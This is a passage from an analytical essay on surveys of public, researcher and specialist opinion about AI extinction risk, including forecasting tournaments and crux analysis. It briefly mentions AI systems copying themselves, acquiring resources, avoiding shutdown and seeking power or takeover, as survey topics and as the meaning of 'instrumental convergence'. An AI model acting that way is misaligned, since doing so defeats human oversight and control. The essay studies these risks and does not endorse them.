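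Heavier users in the same survey are less pessimistic, but the age figures are a reason to be cautious about saying that use is the cause. Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than people of 65 and over, even though more of them are heavy users (37% against 21%) and they have heard more about AI. If use does make people less pessimistic, something else about being young must outweigh that effect.

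Cause may also run the other way, since people who dislike AI can avoid it. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who reported no use in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and pessimism among non-users rose from 46% to 54%, even though it fell slightly in the sample as a whole. We would expect this if some disillusioned users had given up on AI. But there were only about 200 non-users in the first survey and 250 in the second, so the eight-point difference could easily be chance. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times and could check whether those who stopped using AI had already been pessimistic, but its report gives only the totals.

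Some traits affect both AI use and worry about AI. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, against 18% of the very liberal, although more of the very liberal had tried it at some point. Comparing regular users with everyone else therefore partly compares conservatives with liberals. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 liberals and 40 of 100 conservatives are pessimistic, and that using AI doesn't change anyone's opinion. If 18 of the liberals and 28 of the conservatives are regular users, about 48% of regular users will be pessimistic, compared with about 51% of everyone else. Politics alone produces this three-point gap, which is a small part of the 25-point gap in Annenberg's data. Sex could add a little more, since women worry somewhat more than men, and YouGov found that men had used AI for more purposes, including coding (19%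 of men and 7% of women). People who already dislike AI may avoid using it, which could explain much more of the gap than either politics or sex, but a survey taken at one time cannot separate this from a calming effect of using AI.

Knowledge seems to matter even less than use. *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 and found that self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict concern about it. Only one participant claimed to know nothing and only ten called themselves experts, too few to draw conclusions about either extreme. People are also poor judges of their own knowledge, and participants who say they know a lot may have read a great deal of alarming material or a great deal of reassuring material.

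Having worked in technology makes little difference. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey conducted in February and March, found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, against 41% of all adults. About 350 of the 2,177 respondents (16%) had worked in the industry, so the margin of error on the 43% is at least five points. People with experience of the industry were also more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45% of all adults), because more of them had an opinion. If we leave out everyone who gave neither answer, the difference reverses, with 46% of the people with experience concerned against 48% of the whole sample.

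About 54% of people who have worked in the technology industry thought it likely that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all adults, but they were no more afraid of this than others were. The group includes anyone who ever did sales or support for a software company, so its answers are very weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

### Personality and religion

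Demographic and personal traits poorly predict who is worried about AI. Travis M. asked participants to rate 16 concerns about AI, from scams to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4, and averaged each person's ratings to measure their overall concern. A regression on twelve traits, including age, education, income, politics, religiosity and spirituality, explained 8% of the variance in overall concern. In other words, predicting each person's score from all twelve traits would make the squared errors only 8% smaller than guessing the average score for everyone. Being a woman and being spiritual predicted slightly more concern, while the other traits had negligible effects.

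The rating for superintelligence alone is a better measure of belief in AI catastrophe than the average over all 16 concerns, most of which have nothing to do with it. Participants rated superintelligence after reading a description that ended with the possible "end of all life on earth", and it ranked 13th of the 16. Spirituality was the only trait with a notable correlation with this rating, at 0.20, or about 4% of the variance. Sixteen concerns and twelve traits allow 192 correlations, so some will look strong by chance, but this one is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

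Religiosity, which the study measured separately, had no such correlation with worry about superintelligence, though religious participants worried somewhat more about people forming relationships with AI. Travis M. tentatively suggests that people who call themselves spiritual may be more disposed to think about moral and existential questions. This is hard to test without knowing what the participants meant by "spiritual".

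The study also concluded that concern about AI had not become partisan. This does not necessarily contradict YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives, because Travis M. reported correlations with particular concerns only when they were above 0.15. A 17-point gap between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, and including moderates would lower it. A political divide over superintelligence nearly as wide as YouGov's could therefore have existed in October 2025 without being reported.

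### Other countries, and the case of Japan

Pew found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in general in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where it asked (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

In surveys that asked for likely causes of human extinction, Americans and Britons named AI about equally often, whether they wrote their own answers or picked from a list. This is the closest available comparison between countries on extinction, but it is rough because the surveys were up to two years apart. It does suggest that Americans' greater unease about AI in daily life need not come with a greater fear of extinction.

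Comparisons with Asia rely mostly on questions about whether AI will do good. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 41% of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help their country over the next 20 years and 30% expected it mostly to harm. Views were more favourable in Asia than in the West. Kelley and colleagues also surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria in July 2019. Many respondents thought AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens, which doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

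The survey's sampling problems are a reason for caution about international comparisons in general. The researchers recruited from online panels, which in poorer countries over-represent city dwellers. The Indian sample was 70% male with an average age of 30, while the American one was 49% male with an average age of 44. The researchers also say that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving the answers they think are wanted, and advise readers to treat Indian optimism with care. The survey dates from three years before ChatGPT was released.

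People often explain the difference between East and West by pointing to Japan. They make two claims. The first is that the Japanese are less afraid of AI. The second is that stories are the reason, because Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a robot who protects people, while Western children grew up with the Terminator.

The World Risk Poll gives the first claim only a little support, because it found a difference between regions, and Japan is a small part of Asia's population. Kelley and colleagues did not survey Japan at all. Even if Japanese people feel warmly towards robots, that would not show whether they fear an AI catastrophe, since a person can be fond of a household robot and still fear a superintelligence that runs in a data centre.

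The regional result counts against the second claim. If people across Asia view AI more favourably than Westerners do, the cause is probably something many Asian countries share, and Japanese comics are unlikely to explain opinion in India. Faster economic growth or different habits in answering surveys would be better explanations. Western films are a similarly weak explanation for Western fear. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% of Americans had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator*, so about four in five had seen at least one. Exposure that common can't explain why liberals became so much more worried than conservatives after 2023. A proper test of the claim about Japan would put the same question about extinction to Japanese and Western samples, ask which stories the respondents grew up with, and check whether people raised on friendly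 robots were less afraid than others in their own country.

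## What surveys of AI researchers, safety specialists and executives find

In October 2023, the median AI researcher surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The next summer, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, and about 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) present that result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* as a corrective to the talk of extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". The same people could have produced both results, since a researcher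 who sees a 5% chance of extinction could still worry more about something else.

### How one researcher can fit both surveys

Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the basic version, respondents estimated the probability of future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version added a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only catastrophes resulting from human inability to control advanced AI.

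Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run outcome for humanity if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
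| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction, assuming machines that outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and the gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the mention of lost control brought a particular story to mind. A researcher's "5%" seems to be a rough way of saying that the chance is small but worth taking seriously, and the difference between 5% and 10% shouldn't be given much weight.

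The same researchers were unsure about the singularity. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't reach even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording or how people understood it. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Yet the median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of outperforming them at every task was only 10%, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

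The UCL team drew its sample from a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers and offered them no reward. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

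The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer up to three. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people.

The ranking depends on how finely the team divided each subject. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may fall into several categories and others are mild. One answer under "advanced AI" reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI". The share of researchers who worry most about AI catastrophe is therefore probably between 3% and 12%, a small minority.

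A researcher could see a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century and a 90% chance that fake videos will disrupt an election within five years. This person would give 5% as the probability of extinction but name misinformation when asked for a single worry. If every AI researcher held these views, Grace's median would be 5% and the UCL team would have found nobody who named existential risk.

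When 1,345 of Grace's respondents rated 11 worrying scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The UCL survey found the same top worry, but its question, unlike Grace's, couldn't detect a second or third. Karanam's "suggests not" is therefore too strong, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest concern.

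O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that forecasts hide the uncertainty and diversity in a field. That is a fair criticism of headlines that quote only the median, but less fair to Grace and colleagues, who published the spread of answers. Of their respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

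In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, which complicates the survey's conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal technology". The survey didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had modest systems in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

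### The complaint about loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read Grace's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will surpass humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it might happen.

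Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it doesn't explain the results. Only the last question in the table takes superhuman machines for granted, and it produced the lowest mean. If the assumption had inflated people's estimates, that question should have produced the highest. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably lowered their answers, much as members of the public are less likely to pick AI when they must compare it with other threats.

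This comparison gives some support to a broader version of the complaint, that asking only about a catastrophe makes it seem somewhat more likely. When the question covered only extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave it at least a 10% chance. When they had to weigh it against good outcomes, 38% did.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research organisation that ran the survey, Grace adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. That seems right, because showing that many researchers don't dismiss the risk takes far less evidence than establishing that they put it at 5%.

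Some critics are also suspicious of the survey because funders linked to effective altruism have supported AI Impacts. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. AI Impacts publishes its questions, so readers can judge whether they are slanted without settling the dispute over funding.

A more serious problem is that people may have no settled number in mind. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown the odds of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made such an error. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This argument addresses rounding, but not the possibility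 that people form an estimate only when asked and take their sense of scale from the question.

### Who chose to answer

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted for their *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) never took part. One reader suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. But the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so they would have had trouble knowing that the survey asked about such worries. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey.

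AI Impacts' best evidence that activists aren't the reason for its result comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. But the form's example for the lowest level of thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", so some of the experts behind the 5% were giving an opinion on a subject new to them.

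A fairly small response bias could also move the median. On the broader question, about 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of the people who didn't answer would have done the same, the true median for everyone contacted was below 5%. AI Impacts argues convincingly that massive bias is unlikely, but a difference of nine percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it would not be massive. The median might then be 2% or 3%, and the field would still be far from considering the risk negligible.

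In the journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that most groups responded to the survey at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up about a tenth of the field. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the survey's overall estimate.

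Senior researchers may also be less likely to respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and guessed that busy senior people generally do. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, supports her guess. Its respondents had lower productivity and citation scores than nonrespondents and were more likely to work at universities. Mitchell also pointed out that Grace's six venues included none of the main AI ethics conferences, where one would expect more critics who stress present harms.

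The UCL survey has the same problem, and there is less information to assess it. Its final sample was a smaller share of those invited, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

Both surveys are also old for such a fast-changing field. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 and promised the results "soon", but people betting on the outcome at Manifold, a prediction market, were still waiting for them in March 2026.

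### Do sceptical researchers know less about AI safety?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why researchers' estimates of the risk differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various technical terms.

Field describes two views of AI. People who see it as a controllable tool tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner than people who see AI as an uncontrollable agent, who expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

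These are clusters of statements, though, and people don't divide so neatly. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a researcher can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still work on it.

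The finding most relevant to how people form their beliefs is that respondents who knew AI safety concepts better tended to be less dismissive of the risks. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract misstates the figure as the share who had "heard of" the term.) The better respondents knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

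Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, reading it would make more researchers concerned. The correlation between knowing the research and being concerned is consistent with this explanation, but also with at least two others.

First, concern may come before knowledge. Researchers who find the danger plausible have a reason to read about it, while those who think it silly probably won't read much. Second, people may get both from belonging to the same community. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from an AI safety fellowship, where people learn the vocabulary and are concerned about the risk almost by definition. Even a few of them could produce much of a weak correlation. The terms also come from people concerned about the risk, and Yudkowsky coined one of the four, "coherent extrapolated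 volition". The correlation therefore doesn't show that less concerned researchers simply haven't read enough.

Separating these explanations would require teaching the ideas to randomly chosen researchers and seeing whether their views changed. Field tried this on a small scale by giving participants one of four short readings, and found no clear effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so the groups were too small to detect anything but a large change, and reading a short passage teaches someone much less than knowing the literature.

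Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample, where people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk of extinction. This makes the link more credible, but it doesn't show whether thinking about the subject raised their estimates or higher estimates led them to think about it more.

### What safety specialists believe

People who work on AI risk full time give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median year given for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

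The lowest estimate among these specialists equals the median among Grace's researchers. We would expect such a gap even if the specialists knew no more than other researchers, because somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% is unlikely to choose a career in AI safety. The organisers acknowledged this selection effect.

One critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The critic also said the guests had received a reading list promoting some of the conclusions they then endorsed. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading anything, and that their own votes had soon decided which essays got attention. The dispute was mainly about priorities, as the critic had in mind the finding that 43 of the 59 guests wanted more effort to prevent people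 from using AI to seize power, while the group as a whole leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over.

An earlier survey of 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk indicates how much results can depend on who is invited. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what their makers or users intended. The median was 70% among staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and 26% among respondents who named other employers.

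Respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently, which adds to the uncertainty. One of the 59 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not even be bad. Others counted only futures in which human values have little or no influence. The median of 25% combines answers based on these different readings.

### Engineers, founders and executives

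There is much less evidence about the rest of the industry. Both large surveys include researchers at companies, whose answers resemble those of academics. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both groups, and Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. But researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

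But these respondents are people who publish research papers. Most software engineers and founders never do, so they could not have been invited. Field's survey included industry engineers, but its averages for industry are consistent with a group of about 14 people, which is too few to represent any profession. YouGov's group of people who had ever worked in technology is larger but no better a guide, because it mixes every job in the industry.

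The best-known poll of chief executives is Yale's, which surveyed 119 of them at a summit in June 2023. Of these, 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five or ten years, and 58% said it could never happen. The respondents had been invited to the summit and were mostly heads of large companies outside the AI industry, and the 42% agreed only that AI "could" do this. The poll shows what some business leaders were willing to say during the first months of public alarm after ChatGPT, but not what founders of AI companies believed then or believe now.

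Evidence of what founders believe comes mainly from public statements by a few famous ones. They may be sincere, but they are also addressing investors, regulators and possible recruits, and their views can't be taken to represent those of thousands of other founders.

### Experts and the public

The public gives higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than AI researchers do, and safety specialists give higher estimates than either group. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% among Americans. Four months later, the AI researchers Grace surveyed gave a median of 5% for the next 100 years, although their question also covered severe disempowerment, which should have raised their answers. The three samples differ in too many ways for the exact gaps to mean much, but the order is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fear of AI rises or falls with knowledge of it.

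Studies that put the same questions to experts and the public mostly leave extinction aside. O'Donovan and colleagues borrowed questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public did. Yet when choosing from a list of harms, both groups put the same three at the top: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about what AI is good for than about what might go wrong. (The researchers came from 92 countries, but those working in Britain gave broadly similar answers.)

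Bao and colleagues, whose study O'Donovan's team summarises, found that 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Scientists were also more likely than the public to hold a purely favourable view (21% against 4%).

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development's overall value. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than the result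 for a single scenario, such as the one about AI turning against people.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that AI researchers tend towards a "deficit model" of the public's fears, in which people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. In Grace's survey, about 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field similarly attributes the sceptical researchers' views to unfamiliarity with safety research.

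## What happens when believers and sceptics forecast and argue together

If Field is right that some sceptics don't know the research on AI risk, explaining it to them at length should make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice by asking people who disagreed about AI catastrophe to forecast and argue together. Both times they finished almost as far apart as they had started.

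### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists or superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of accurate prediction, mostly on geopolitical questions no more than two years ahead. The specialists included well-published AI researchers, but also graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who studied existential risk in general.

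The organisers set 172 questions, on subjects from the price of hydrogen to human extinction. Participants worked in stages and in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). Accuracy is hard to reward when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100, because the organisers can't wait until then to score the forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss an alternative called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's judgments. Someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely but expects superforecasters to say 0.5% does best by predicting 0.5%, and has to think about the superforecasters' reasons to guess well. The method's weakness is that it doesn't penalise a mistake that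 everyone shares.

The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found that specialists also gave higher estimates for other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, but that the difference was much larger for AI.

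The specialists differed from the superforecasters in their social circles as well as their expertise. A commenter in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. As in Field's survey, belonging to a community that takes AI risk seriously may explain some of the concern, so the eightfold difference in estimates doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

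*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. This is odd in theory, because Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing, since each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. But real people seldom start from the same probabilities, an objection that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also raises.

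Karger and colleagues think the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so when no result would soon prove them wrong. The researchers note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimates suggest that they judged other people's views poorly. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who expects danger only from machines far more intelligent than humans would also forecast little harm in the near future and much more in the distant future.

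### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Some readers blamed the tournament itself. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

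Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended some of them.

Participants earned an hourly rate for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this may be the most important century in history, and could question experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other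 side, and they summarised each other's views.

Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant that humanity died out, or that for at least a million years its population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. This narrow definition excluded a world in which machines ruled several billion people.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
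|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |

The sceptics showed no clear shift as a group. Their median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, and nearly as many sceptics lowered their estimates as raised them. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group.

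Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but their reasons had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, possibly from the discussions, and the sixth gave no reason.

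These 22 people were clearly hard to persuade, but we can learn less from them about anyone else. If the tournament had persuaded a sceptic to worry, that person's estimate would have been too high for an invitation to the second project, so the researchers had in effect selected sceptics who had already gone through four months of argument without being persuaded. Small shifts are also common when opponents collaborate on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

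### Searching for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the likelihood of existential catastrophe. The researchers wanted questions that would be answered by 2030. They chose some three dozen from about 250 ideas, then asked participants how likely the event in each question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. They used these answers to calculate how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

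A good crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance, so they rank low as a crux.

The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

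| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A report of these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, and only the absence of one would bring them closer. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers need a single probability for the report, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Blake's odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 31.5 to 68.5, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

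0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

or about one point less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.)

Even this small improvement depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster who expected the news to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points, a reduction of only about 8%. The crux would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs, by 23% in one case.

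Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 0.3% and the second to 50%. They agree about what the evidence means, yet the gap between them has doubled. To move the first person from 0.1% to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

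The two sides also trusted different people. For each side, the most informative question that could be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were merely deferring to friends. They think participants assumed that new evidence must have appeared if someone whose reasoning they trusted had changed their mind. That is sensible, but it means that a change of mind on one side may do little to persuade the other.

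Some events that are prominent in public debate made no difference to the forecast of the median member of either group. These included US economic growth averaging 4% a year until 2030 and a government requirement to test AI systems before release.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other. When they asked participants for the other side's best arguments, the answers largely matched that side's own. Sceptics could explain why AI systems with different goals might all seek power, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be difficult. However, the researchers judged the match themselves, and a person can list an argument without understanding how strong it is. Still, the sceptics spent far more time on the subject than Field's short readings required, and their estimates hardly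 changed.

Different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement between believers and sceptics, since no single crux closed much of the gap. Several surprises together might close more of it, but the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to more than one at once.

The two groups differed much more about the longer term, though both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of intellectual work (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the sceptics expected robotics to lag behind and some important tasks to still require people. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist without being widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the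 future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

The groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of harm over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, the range included AI halving the human population or causing a severe fall in how people rate their own lives. The table gives medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptical | Concerned |
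|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome and the concerned 40%. The groups agreed less than these figures suggest, because they had different disasters in mind. For the period before 2100, the concerned gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned did that people would misuse AI in ways that made life much worse (4% against 2%). Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a thousand years ahead. But the answers show that people who doubt AI will cause extinction this century may still worry about it, and one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

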